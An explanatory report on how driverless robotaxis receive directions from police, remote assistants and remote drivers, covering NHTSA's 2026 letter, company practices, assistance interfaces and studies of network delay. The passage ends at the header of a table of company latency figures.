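# Directing a driverless car: remote operators, first responders and the controls they have

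## What is missing when a driverless car cannot be told what to do?

A driverless car drives on public roads with nobody inside whose job is to take over. The hardware and software that do the driving make up its automated driving system, or ADS. The best-known driverless cars are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers around a city. Bloomberg reporter Stillman names Alphabet's Waymo as the leading operator in the United States in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The lawyer Fischer (2026) writes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that by July 2026 the leading operators together were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week.

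First responders (police officers, firefighters and ambulance workers) have always been able to deal with a car in the wrong place by talking to the driver. Police Chief Magazine's *Traffic Safety Initiatives* notes in general terms that responders' dealings with cars change as the human driver's role shrinks. The change is drastic in a driverless car, because nobody inside can take an order. Crash counts, the usual measure of safety, don't capture this problem, since they leave out a car that blocks a fire engine without crashing. Driverless cars do well on that measure. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece in Streetsblog USA, cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers.

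### An order at a blocked street

Suppose a police officer is standing in a narrow one-way street with a building on fire at the far end. A car turns in, and the officer holds up a palm, makes a pushing motion and points to an alley the car has just passed. The officer wants the driver to back up and leave through the alley.

A human driver manages this in a few seconds and hardly notices that it takes several steps. The driver:

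1. notices the officer;
2. recognises that this person has the authority to direct traffic;
3. works out what the gestures mean;
4. accepts that the order outranks the one-way sign;
5. reverses and turns into the alley;
6. asks through the window if any of it is unclear.

A car with no driver can fail at every one of these.

A driverless car has to notice what is around it before it can follow directions, and cars in service have failed to do so. In a July 2026 letter, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), listed flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones among the things driverless cars had failed to recognise and respond to. A car that misses all of those will probably also miss an officer giving directions.

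It is hard to specify who has the authority to direct a driverless car. A uniform is good evidence, but a construction worker without one may also be allowed to direct traffic, while a prankster in a reflective vest is not. Tesla leaves part of this problem to a person. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, a responder who needs the company's help with a Cybercab, its robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, must be in uniform and ready to show a badge or other official identification to a camera on the car. This is a reasonable check on impostors, but it delays a responder who has no time to spare.

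The gestures mean little without knowledge of the surrounding street. A push of the hand could mean "stay there" or "go back", and the pointing finger is useful only if the software has identified the alley as somewhere a car can go.

Developers build an ADS to obey signs and signals, but an officer often wants a car to do what they forbid. Streetsblog USA gives the example of an officer who waves traffic through against the signal. A human driver knows to follow the officer, but an ADS needs an explicit rule for when a person with legitimate authority can override its normal behaviour. The Streetsblog piece argues that regulators should make that rule part of the safety test.

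A car that understands an officer's instruction to take an alley might still be unable to comply if the alley lies outside the conditions the developer designed the system for. A driver who is unsure which alley the officer means can ask through the window, "That alley, the one with the bins?" This takes two seconds, and the officer nods. An automated driving system (ADS) can also send a question, called a prompt, but it goes to a remote assistant in an office, who has to work out what the officer means through the car's cameras.

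A car that doesn't notice the scene will generally drive into it. If any later step fails, the car tends to stop at the edge, in somebody's way.

### Why the car stops, and what the stop can cost

The car at the edge of the scene may be doing what its developers intended. The vocabulary for describing its automation comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into Levels 0 to 5. The levels depend on how much of the driving task the system performs for a sustained period. That task includes steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. SAE reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Level 3 and above.

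At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the ADS requests it. At Level 4, the ADS needs no such person, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions (streets, weather, speeds) the developer designed it for. Level 5 has no such limit. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are Level 4 systems. Driverless operation means that the ADS drives with nobody in the vehicle standing by to take over.

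A person or system must still respond when the ADS cannot keep driving, for example because a sensor has failed or the software cannot interpret the street ahead. This response is called the fallback. In a Level 4 car, the ADS performs it by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. At best the car stops in a parking space, and at worst in its current lane.

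Stopping is a sound default. A car whose software has misread its surroundings does less harm at rest than in motion, and most of the time it only annoys a few drivers behind it. But stopping mainly reduces the risk of a crash, and an emergency scene has other risks. In the burning one-lane street, a car that stops ten metres short of the officer has hit nobody, but it blocks the ambulance behind it, and anyone there would tell a human driver to move.

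The National Association of City Transportation Officials, which has more than 100 member cities and transit agencies, reports that its members' first responders have been unable to move automated vehicles quickly from emergency scenes, among other difficulties. The association raised the problem in a comment letter to the federal regulator, which it summarizes in *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman that people who arrive at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

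In Germany, traffic rules can cause a driverless car to stop. According to *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), the Road Traffic Act has since 2021 required a Level 4 car to be able to enter a minimal risk condition whenever it could continue only by breaking the traffic code. The car then alerts a "technical supervisor", a remote human who can approve a manoeuvre the car has proposed or suggest a different one. The car must check the manoeuvre and may refuse it if it would endanger somebody. A 2022 ordinance adds that the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop, and whether it was necessary, before the car leaves the minimal risk condition.

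Each of those requirements has a reason, but together they add a good deal of procedure after an officer waves and before the car moves. Before that procedure began, the software would also have to determine whether reversing up a one-way street still counts as a breach once an officer has ordered it.

### NHTSA's letter of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, Morrison wrote to the developers of driverless systems that NHTSA had found "a clear pattern" over the past several months of driverless vehicles interfering with law enforcement and other first responders. Besides the missed flares and cones, the agency had documented cars that drove straight into active emergency scenes and cars that blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. He noted that human drivers who impede such work face fines and even jail.

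Morrison also said that emergency scenes should not count as "edge cases", the engineering term for rare and extreme situations. He called the inability to detect such a scene and respond properly a "functional insufficiency". The letter does not define the phrase, but safety engineers generally use it when a system works as built and still falls short of what the situation demands, rather than when a part has broken. On that reading, a developer cannot answer the complaint by showing that every component worked.

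He told the developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately and said the agency would schedule meetings with them "by month's end" to hear their solutions. He said NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers against developers that did not address significant safety concerns.

As Fischer points out, the letter is a call to action and not a binding rule, and it names no company and sets no performance standard. It also does not give the number, dates or places of the incidents. The phrase "multiple instances" is enough to establish that the problem recurs, but not to work out how often a driverless car gets in the way per mile driven, or whether the trend reflects worse behaviour or simply more cars.

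The agency is also easing some of its requirements while it warns developers. Its press release on the letter, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, includes both the warning and a list of vehicle standards that the agency is rewriting and exemptions that it is making easier to get. Stillman reports that one proposal, from June 2026, would drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. There may be good reasons for that, but a firefighter cannot simply climb into a car without pedals and drive it away.

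It is unclear what came of the meetings. About a week after the letter, Morrison told Stillman that they would take place in the coming weeks. At the end of July, NHTSA opened a public docket on new guidance for developers, on subjects including emergency responders and remote assistance. The guidance will replace a 2017 document, according to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. On July 31, the agency published a longer account of its work since April 2025, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It records a November 2025 workshop that included a roundtable on emergency responder interactions, but does not mention the July letter or the meetings.

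On September 3, the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, published a national strategy, *America Leads* (2026). According to a legal summary, Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles*, the guidance on responders was still being prepared then and will be voluntary. Developers therefore had no new federal duty two months after a letter called the situation unacceptable. Neither the agency's July account nor Mondaq's summary states whether developers met Morrison or brought him workable solutions.

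### Four substitutes for the driver

Responders and officials have four ways to get an order to a car that has no driver. A remote operator can advise the car or drive it. The car's perception software can try to read an officer's signals. A responder at the vehicle may be able to disengage the automated driving system (ADS) and move the car by hand or, in a Cybercab, by touchscreen. Officials can also send an order to a company's whole fleet, such as an emergency geofence, a message naming an area that the cars must leave and avoid.

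These remedies address different parts of the exchange in the burning street. A remote operator can apply human judgement to the gestures and to the conflict with the one-way sign, but needs a working connection and enough colleagues on shift. That is a real worry when something like the San Francisco power cut leaves many cars in trouble at once. Perception software doesn't depend on a remote operator, but it has to get every step right without human help. Controls at the vehicle bypass the problem of understanding, but a responder has to operate them, and Morrison says responders have no hands to spare. A geofence can keep later cars out of the street but is poorly suited to telling one car which alley to use.

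Companies already rely on remote operators. Senator Edward Markey (2026), who investigated the practice, wrote to NHTSA that these operators help guide the vehicles through difficult or uncertain driving situations, and complained that the companies' standards and qualifications for the job vary widely. "Help guide" covers two different activities, which SAE separates in the 2021 edition of J3016.

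SAE defines remote assistance as the "event-driven provision" of information or advice by a human at a distance to a vehicle in driverless operation. It is meant to let the trip continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. In remote driving, a remote driver performs some or all of the driving task, or the fallback, in real time, which includes braking, steering, accelerating and changing gear. If a car needs to reverse in an alley, for example, a remote assistant gives the ADS information or advice and the ADS does the reversing, whereas a remote driver reverses the car directly.

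Shi and colleagues reviewed usage outside the standard and found the same terms used for different tasks and different terms used for the same task. A paper for a United Nations road safety forum uses "remote management" for driving, monitoring and assisting from a distance, while another group of researchers reserves it for work that involves no driving, such as dispatching cars. An industry association calls remote assistance "indirect control" and remote driving "direct control". SAE avoids "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently, but many still use it. Some researchers add another category, "remote intervention", for commands such as starting a safe stop or switching the ADS off. Definitions of "remote" also differ. Under J3016, a remote driver may sit inside the car if they are out of the driver's seat and do not use the built-in controls, whereas several other documents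 place the remote driver outside the vehicle.

Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing remote assistance from remote driving by what the car does with the operator's input. They divide an ADS into three stages: sensing the surroundings, planning a path, and acting on the steering, throttle and brakes. If the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, the operator is assisting and the ADS still drives, but if it goes directly to the acting stage, the operator is driving. The distinction doesn't depend on the operator's equipment. A person could turn a steering wheel to show that the car should go around an object, and this would be remote assistance as long as the software treats the movement as a hint about the object.

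The test is clearer than the definitions it builds on, and it fits the alley well. An assistant who marks the alley as drivable adds to the plan, and the ADS can still check, change or reject that plan. But if the alley lies outside the operational design domain, as Shi and colleagues note, the ADS can no longer reliably avoid a collision, and the assistant has to watch the car the whole way.

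## How does a remote assistant help a car that is stuck?

A remote assistant's main job is to answer prompts from the ADS. Much of the public detail about this exchange comes from an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey. On February 3, 2026, Markey wrote to seven companies: Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and the truck developer Aurora. He asked each company 14 questions, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Eleven covered how the remote operation is run, including its location and drug testing, and the other three covered crashes, training and internal policies. His staff then sent follow-up inquiries.

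The inquiry relies on the companies' own answers, which Markey's office published in one file, so it is better evidence of what they claim than of what their assistants do in practice. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants step in. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote only that the frequency "varies". In Waymo's letter, Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, treated the figures as trade secrets and argued that a raw count of prompts is little help in judging how well the ADS drives.

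### One request at Waymo, from start to finish

Waymo described the job in a May 2024 post, *Fleet response*, when its cars were covering tens of thousands of miles a day with no driver. By February 17, 2026, when it described the job again in the letter to Markey and in a public post, *Advice, not control*, the cars were driving more than four million miles a week. The accounts agree on the basics, and the letter also explains how Waymo divides the prompts among its staff.

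In the 2024 post's example, the cones at a construction site stand in an unusual pattern. They might shift the lane or close it, and the ADS can't tell which lane they are meant to close, so it sends a prompt. According to the letter, the ADS does this whenever more context might help, even if it could confidently continue alone.

Waymo's assistants do not watch a car or group of cars for signs of trouble. This saves a lot of staff time, but the software has to detect that something is unusual before an assistant can help. A car that fails to detect the flares and cones in NHTSA's complaint may not send a question.

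Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant who is certified for that type of request. Each assistant's account gives access only to the tools they have trained on. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether the seats are clean, while suggesting a path around an obstacle is among the hardest.

The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the software perceives. Comparing the two can show where the software has misread the street. The assistant can also rewind the video to see what happened before they joined.

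Sometimes the assistant only has to answer yes or no, as when the car's software detects a possible collision and a person confirms that it happened. For the cones, the assistant says which lane is closed. In other cases the assistant can request a particular lane or propose a path for the car's software to evaluate. The closest published match to the officer's alley is a picture in the 2024 post of a narrow, blocked street where a truck needed to get by. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but the assistant's guidance helped this one make more room.

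Before the car moves, the ADS compares the suggested path with what its sensors currently detect. In a video that McNamara cites, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant again proposes that it merge, and it does. McNamara wrote that Waymo tests this ability to refuse unsafe paths in every software release. He did not say how often cars refuse paths in service.

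The automated driving system (ADS) can use sensors to measure where a cyclist is, but it is much harder for it to check an assistant's answer about what a scene means. If the assistant names the wrong lane as closed, the car may enter the lane that is actually closed because it is physically clear. In one case, a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

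The ADS keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and it keeps using new information from its sensors. For example, a truck that was hiding half the cones might pull away, so that the ADS no longer needs help. Waymo reports that the ADS resolves the vast majority of prompts before a person answers. If so, the number of prompts would greatly overstate how often humans influence the driving, but only Waymo can check this.

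Waymo puts the average wait for an answer at "a matter of seconds". The connection adds little to this, as its median one-way latency is a quarter of a second or less. Most of the rest is the time a person needs to look and think. An average can hide longer waits, though, and those could delay an ambulance behind the car.

The assistant then returns to the pool for the next prompt. Advice does not always get the car moving. The ADS may stop because it determines that stopping is safest, and if it cannot resume later, Waymo sends roadside staff to drive the car away manually. If the connection fails, the ADS looks for a place to pull over.

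All seven companies told Markey that the ADS would ignore dangerous advice. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, the safety researcher Koopman strongly disagrees with any suggestion, including in company letters, that assistants therefore have no role in safety. He is right, because even if the ADS never steers into a cyclist, a person who tells it which lane is open or what a flashing light means changes what it does next.

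Waymo's programme has had one outside review, a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent several days at one of its sites and examined whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. According to McNamara, the audit confirmed that Waymo follows an industry best practice for the job. His summary covers training and procedure but gives no measure of how often the assistants' answers were right.

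### The Event Response Team

Waymo has a separate Event Response Team for crashes and police stops, which involve dealing with people as well as with the ADS. Its members are the company's most senior assistants, and all of them work in the United States, whereas about half of Waymo's assistants overall work in the Philippines. The team talks to police and the rider, arranges towing, and gathers the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that Waymo needs for its reports to regulators.

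Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes handling such field events as the team's primary purpose. It covers a shooting in Austin in which an officer was in contact with Waymo while he disengaged a car's automated driving system and moved the car manually.

This team is the closest thing the officer in the burning street has to a driver who will answer through the window, but the prompt has to reach the team first. Waymo matches prompts to assistants by the type of request, and how the ADS distinguishes a police roadblock from an ordinary obstruction is not explained in the letter. If the ADS gets that wrong, the first person to see the officer's gestures could be an assistant without the special training.

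Besides giving advice, a specially trained member of the team can move a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder. They can make it creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this only in training.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows what remote staff do after a crash. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

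At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was driving empty up the next street at 17 mph. A nine-year-old got out of a car in the oncoming queue and ran across the road from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car braked but hit the child, who fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost at once.

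A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb north of the crash site, where it stayed until the police arrived. A driver would normally have made the call and moved the car.

The NTSB does not state whether the assistant belonged to the Event Response Team, though the task and location both fit. It also gives no times for the call or the move, so the case does not show how quickly the arrangement works. McNamara wrote that Waymo designs the ADS to pull over after a collision whether or not a human confirms it, yet this car went to the kerb after an assistant directed it there. The investigation may explain the discrepancy.

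### What the human supplies

An assistant who names a lane intervenes at a different point in the software from one who draws a path. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts published designs by where the human intervenes, using the same three stages of sensing, planning and acting as Shi and colleagues. It lists four kinds of design, apart from those in which an operator drives with a wheel and pedals.

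| What the human supplies | Who checks for collisions | Which blockage it solves |
|---|---|---|
| A trajectory: a path, with a speed along it | The human | The software cannot sense the street properly or cannot plan |
| Waypoints: points for the car to follow | The ADS | The software sees the street but finds no acceptable way through |
| A choice among paths that the ADS proposes | The ADS | The software has found several ways through and needs a decision |
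| A correction to what the ADS perceives | The ADS, except for whatever the human has cleared | The software has mistaken something harmless for an obstacle |

When the operator sends the car a trajectory, the operator takes over both sensing and planning, and the car only has to follow the path. This can rescue a car whose software has failed in several ways at once. In one design, the operator sends a few metres of trajectory at a time, and the car stops at the end of each piece unless the next has arrived. However, only the operator is looking out for hazards such as cyclists, and Majstorović and colleagues class the method as remote driving.

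The operator sets waypoints by clicking on a map or a camera image. Software joins the points into a path, and the ADS follows it while avoiding any obstacles it detects, so the car may not pass exactly through each point. A slow connection does less harm because the ADS reacts to traffic by itself. But the operator can't adjust the route much once the car is moving, so the car may stop and start a lot.

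Choosing among paths is less work for the operator. The software generates many feasible paths, groups similar ones, and displays the best of each group over the video. The operator picks one, and the ADS smooths it and keeps it clear of obstacles. This method needs more working software than the others, and the operator can choose only from the paths the software finds. Early versions favoured paths within the lane markings, which are little help when the car can only get out by crossing a marking.

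The operator can correct what the car perceives by outlining an object on the screen and marking the area as free space or as an obstacle. This suits a car that has stopped for a drifting plastic bag, but mistakes are harder to catch with this method than with the others. When an operator supplies waypoints or picks a path, the car's own perception still provides a check on human error. Marking an area as free space overrides that perception, so if the "bag" is actually a rock, the correction removes the detection that would have made the car brake.

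In the burning street, an assistant might need more than one of these methods. If the software has mistaken smoke for a wall, someone has to correct that error before it will treat any path through the smoke as clear. The assistant could then set waypoints to lead the car into the alley. Neither method determines whether the car is allowed to reverse up a one-way street to get there.

### Paths that come with a legal warning

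Majstorović and Diermeyer argue in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (2023) that in earlier designs, the operator often couldn't see how a path would take the car beyond its operational design domain, which they define to include traffic rules. So in their design, the car labels each path it proposes with the limits it would have to relax.

When the car can't continue within its normal limits, it sends a prompt and temporarily adds the blockage to its map. It then opens up a set of areas and manoeuvres that are normally off limits. In the first simulations these were, from most to least acceptable, bus driveways, parking areas, sidewalks, off-road ground and crossing a solid line. The software searches the enlarged map for routes, and scores each segment with a cost:

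cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ ÷ preference

Preference is a number that is higher for more acceptable segments, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much acceptability matters compared with length. Suppose, for illustration, that w₁ is 1, w₂ is 100, a bus driveway has a preference of 5 and a sidewalk has a preference of 2. The total is 90 + 100/5 = 110 for a 90-metre route along the driveway and 70 + 100/2 = 120 for a 70-metre route along the sidewalk. The software chooses the driveway because its total is lower, even though the route is longer.

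The search usually keeps no more than three routes, because a longer list could overwhelm the operator. A second step turns each route into a path the car can follow, including manoeuvres in reverse. The operator sees the labelled paths in a 3D scene, where the software highlights the one with the best score. After the operator chooses a path, the ADS checks that it is valid and follows it. The ADS can still stop and request help again at any point.

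The operator is responsible for whether it is legal to leave the normal limits, and the vehicle is responsible for the driving and for safety. This is close to the German arrangement, in which a technical supervisor approves a manoeuvre the car proposes. This division also leaves the human to judge whether breaking a rule is reasonable in the circumstances, which is the part the software does worst.

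The car can only offer exceptions that its developers have thought of. The only traffic rule on that first list was the one about solid lines, so the software couldn't have proposed reversing up a one-way street, even if an officer wanted it to. Majstorović and Diermeyer demonstrated the operator's display in a driving simulator. This showed that the method can produce sensible paths, but not whether operators would judge the legal question well under pressure.

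### How Zoox and Motional do it

The companies' systems combine several of these methods. Zoox's assistants, called TeleGuidance tacticians, can see and hear what the ADS's sensors pick up and can see its planned next move, according to the company's letter to Markey. Sound could help near an emergency, where a siren may be the first clue. A tactician might assess the scene or suggest a path.

When a Zoox car meets a construction zone it hasn't seen before, a technician gets an alert on screen and draws a new route with the mouse, according to a New York Times description quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*. Majstorović and colleagues would call this waypoint guidance. They also cite a 2022 Zoox video that demonstrates corrections to a car's perception.

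Zoox and Waymo differ, at least in their written statements, on whether remote staff monitor the cars. Zoox wrote that TeleGuidance monitors its fleet, though tacticians join in only when the ADS sends a prompt. In a letter exempting Zoox from some federal requirements, NHTSA also noted the company's statement that tacticians would monitor the operation to ensure the safety of passengers and vehicles. A person watching closely might spot a car that has driven into a fire scene without requesting help. Zoox did not claim that its tacticians do this, and "monitors" could mean anything from watching live video to checking a list of cars.

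Motional told Markey that it does not use remote assistance operators, but it described "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who do much the same job. For instance, when a car meets an unusual traffic control at a pickup point, it stops and sends the agent an explanation of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area.

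Motional's *Smart Choices* describes a car that can only proceed by crossing a lane divider, which its programming forbids. By the time the remote agent looks, the software has already generated several solutions, and the agent needs to confirm one. This is similar to choosing among proposed paths.

Motional's letter also covers emergency scenes, where an agent may, in limited circumstances, direct the car to move or to stop safely while the situation is assessed. If remote help fails, the company may send staff to the car.

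The same letter contains one of the few figures on what assistants help with. In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, the share was about 6 percent, after the company had improved the software's ability to change lanes and avoid objects. Motional has not disclosed the total number of interactions, so these shares do not show whether that number fell.

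May Mobility's assistants also approve or suggest driving choices when the car would go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. Tesla's assistants can change a car's path and send it single commands, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves at low speed.

### Commands on a tablet

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed an interface in which a remote operator gives the car commands such as "Bypass from Left", and asked people with experience of remote driving what they thought of it. The idea is that pressing a command takes a second, whereas steering the car remotely around a fallen branch takes much longer and is easy to get wrong.

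One interface for remote operators runs on a tablet. Most of the screen shows the car and its surroundings from behind and above, and the software marks whatever has stopped the car, for example by circling police vehicles in red. A short menu beside the picture shows commands that fit the situation, and a second tab has the full list. Some commands open further choices. After selecting "Reroute", the operator can ask for an alternative route, confirm or cancel. The operator can also draw a path on a map or tell the car what an object is.

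The menu depends on the software identifying why the car has stopped. Tener and Lanir assume that it usually will, which is plausible for a branch in the road. But at an emergency scene, according to NHTSA, the software often fails to recognize the situation. The operator would then have to work out the problem alone and search the full list.

The prototype was a set of 175 linked screens made from simulated images. It covered three situations: police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic, and a stationary obstacle. Fourteen people tried it in video calls of about 90 minutes each. Twelve had extensive experience operating unmanned ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and the other two had helped develop such systems. They talked through what they were doing, resolved each situation with different commands, and filled in two questionnaires.

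Thirteen of the 14 thought guiding a car by commands was realistic and desirable. The fourteenth thought it could work only if every vehicle on the road were autonomous. Four of the 13 added that it depends on the situation, and one of those four guessed that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten.

On a usability scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), the interface scored 2.775 overall, close to the 2.82 average from 21 earlier studies of other systems. It did better than that benchmark on usefulness (2.357 against 2.8) but worse on information quality (3.464 against 3.02). On a second questionnaire, which measured acceptance from −2 to 2, it scored 0.885 for usefulness and 1.053 for satisfaction. These are respectable results for a first design, but the study had 14 participants, so small differences from the benchmark do not mean much.

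The participants' complaints are more informative than the scores. Several wanted "Progress Slowly" to be clearer, and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or roll forward and then stop. Several wanted a rear view before ordering a U-turn, which would matter just as much to someone backing a car away from a fire. Others worried that operators might treat the view from behind the car as a driving game because it looked like one.

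Tener and Lanir also suggest that when the operator and the ADS disagree, the operator should be able to overrule the car if the obstacle is a matter of logic, such as a solid line that stops it from passing an animal in the road. If the obstacle is physical, such as a wall, the car's decision should stand. This division is sensible, but it depends on somebody correctly telling the two kinds apart. Their own examples include a shadow as a logical obstacle and a deep puddle as a physical one, and these can look much alike on a screen.

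The experiment could not show that commands save time. Nothing on the screens moved in real time, so participants couldn't judge the speed of other vehicles, and they could draw a route only through points the designers had prepared. Tener and Lanir also note that an operator who presses a button still has to watch until the car finishes the manoeuvre. They planned a further experiment to directly compare commands with remote driving.

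Four participants said they would rather have a steering wheel and pedals at the busy junction. One said she wanted the car to respond immediately and to be able to change her mind if, say, a motorcycle entered the junction. Tener and Lanir's proposed workstation has a wheel and pedals as well as the tablet.

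## When can a remote person drive the car, and what does delay do?

Remote driving works as a loop:

1. a camera on the car captures an image;
2. a computer in the car compresses the image so that it fits through a mobile network;
3. the network carries it to the operator's office;
4. a computer there unpacks the image and displays it;
5. the operator looks, decides what to do and moves the wheel or a pedal;
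6. the network carries the command back;
7. the car's actuators, which work the steering and brakes, carry it out.

The operator sees the result only after later images have been through the first four steps.

The network may cause less than half of the delay in remote driving. In his doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, Neumeier (2023) estimated a total delay of 200 milliseconds for a route through the German city of Ingolstadt: 55 for the network round trip, 20 for lost data and 125 for the car's sensors and actuators. Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, built a driving simulator that used no mobile network, and a turn of the wheel still took 413 milliseconds to appear on the operator's screen.

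### How far the car travels in the meantime

The distance a car covers during a delay is simple to work out:

distance = speed × delay

In 0.3 seconds, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 4.7 metres at 35 mph. A remote driver also needs time to react, just as a driver in the car does. The table uses an assumed reaction time of one second, although real reaction times vary a lot.

| Speed | During a 0.3 s delay | During a 1 s reaction | Total before the brakes act |
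|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 5.8 m |
| 35 mph | 4.7 m | 15.6 m | 20.3 m |

This calculation has to use the round-trip delay. If a child steps into the road, the car doesn't slow down until the picture has reached the operator and the command has come back. Companies usually quote one-way delays, which cover only half of the trip.

A small cut in speed is enough to make up for the extra stopping distance caused by delay. Suppose braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. A driver on board who takes one second to react needs about 33 metres to stop from 35 mph. A remote driver with a further 0.3 seconds of delay can stop in the same distance from about 32 mph. Neumeier designed an algorithm that lowers the speed limit as delay rises, taking account of braking, curves and the car in front. On the Ingolstadt route it brought the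 speed down to about 42 km/h, only 3 km/h below a typical drive. He notes that this result is theoretical and still needs road tests.

The effect of delay on steering is harder to fix. Drivers make small corrections all the time and judge each one by how the car responds. If nothing seems to happen, a remote driver may turn the wheel further, then have to undo the extra turn when the delayed video shows the car responding, and the car starts to weave.

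### Where the 300-millisecond warning comes from

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warns that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 simulator study by Neumeier and colleagues. Neumeier also describes the study in his thesis.

Twenty-eight licensed drivers used a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors to drive a slalom around pylons, follow a winding road and park between other vehicles. Each person did all three tasks with no added delay and with added round-trip delays of 300 and 600 milliseconds, split equally between the two directions. The equipment contributed another 67 milliseconds.

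Delay affected the slalom most. The median speed there fell from 20 km/h with no added delay to 18 km/h with the smaller delay and 15 km/h with the larger one, and drivers left their lane significantly more often with the larger delay. On the winding road, the smaller delay had little effect on driving, but the larger one made drivers drift more within the lane. Parking, at about 4 km/h, showed no significant difference even with the larger delay. Drivers still found the work harder as the delay grew, with their median workload score rising from 4.5 to 7.5 and then to 13.

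Neumeier concludes that a round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds is good enough for skilled, trained operators, but describes the results as first tendencies that need more complex studies. The 300-millisecond figure therefore has some basis, but Markey's office compares it with one-way delays from the companies. A link with a delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction already has a 300-millisecond round trip, so the companies' figures look worse for remote driving than the comparison suggests, though parking at walking pace was fine with twice that delay. The office acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous latency for remote assistance, which is what most of the companies do.

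The 2026 experiment by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays. Twenty-five people, with an average age of 27.5, drove a simulated car past construction sites, pedestrians and broken traffic signals. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds to the 413 already in the system, so the total delay was 513 or 713 milliseconds, well past the 300-millisecond mark. They also set the video bitrate, the amount of data sent per second, to low or moderate.

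People could still drive with the longer delay. With the better video, their average speed stayed within 2 km/h of their speed in the best condition, but the researchers could not show this with the poorer video. Drivers changed steering direction more often with the longer delay, which fits the weaving problem. They also crashed 2.29 times as often, but crashes were rare and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.69 to 7.55, so the delay could have had no effect or a very large one.

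The researchers put more weight on heart rate, which they say rose with both delay and poor video. This result needs checking, because they write that the time between heartbeats fell, but their table shows it rising, which is impossible if the heart was beating faster.

### Unsteady connections and frozen pictures

An operator can get used to a constant delay by turning the wheel slightly early and waiting for the car to respond. If the delay keeps changing, the same early turn may be well timed at one corner and too late at the next. Lost frames can freeze the video, and a frozen picture of an empty street looks exactly like a live one. When the video resumes, the car seems to jump, so the operator has to work out where it is before steering again.

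*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier research in which remote drivers coped better with small, stable delays than with highly variable ones. Neumeier could not confirm this. His participants drove a route on which the one-way delay changed between sections, ranging from zero to 250 milliseconds. He had to compare the results with those from a different, winding road, and the median speed was 53 km/h with the varying delay, against 31 to 38 km/h on the winding road. He warns that the difference between the roads could have had a huge effect, so his experiment does little to settle the matter. I still find the case for constant delay stronger than the case against it.

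Network delays vary a good deal. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite city driving tests in the United States in which 4G delays averaged about 82 milliseconds, and an OECD study that recorded American delays of up to 358 milliseconds. An operator who trains on a typical connection may therefore have to work with a much slower one.

Darkness and rain make the video harder to use. Neumeier showed people compressed clips of ten real drives, asked whether they would trust themselves to drive remotely with that picture, and received 70 usable responses. At least one version was good enough for eight of the scenes. No version was good enough for the other two, a suburban street on a rainy night and a highway in the rain at dawn or dusk. Fire crews also work on rainy nights, and smoke and flashing lights are unlikely to make the video clearer.

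### The delays that companies reported

Markey asked the seven companies for their average and worst-case delays. These are the one-way figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published:

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
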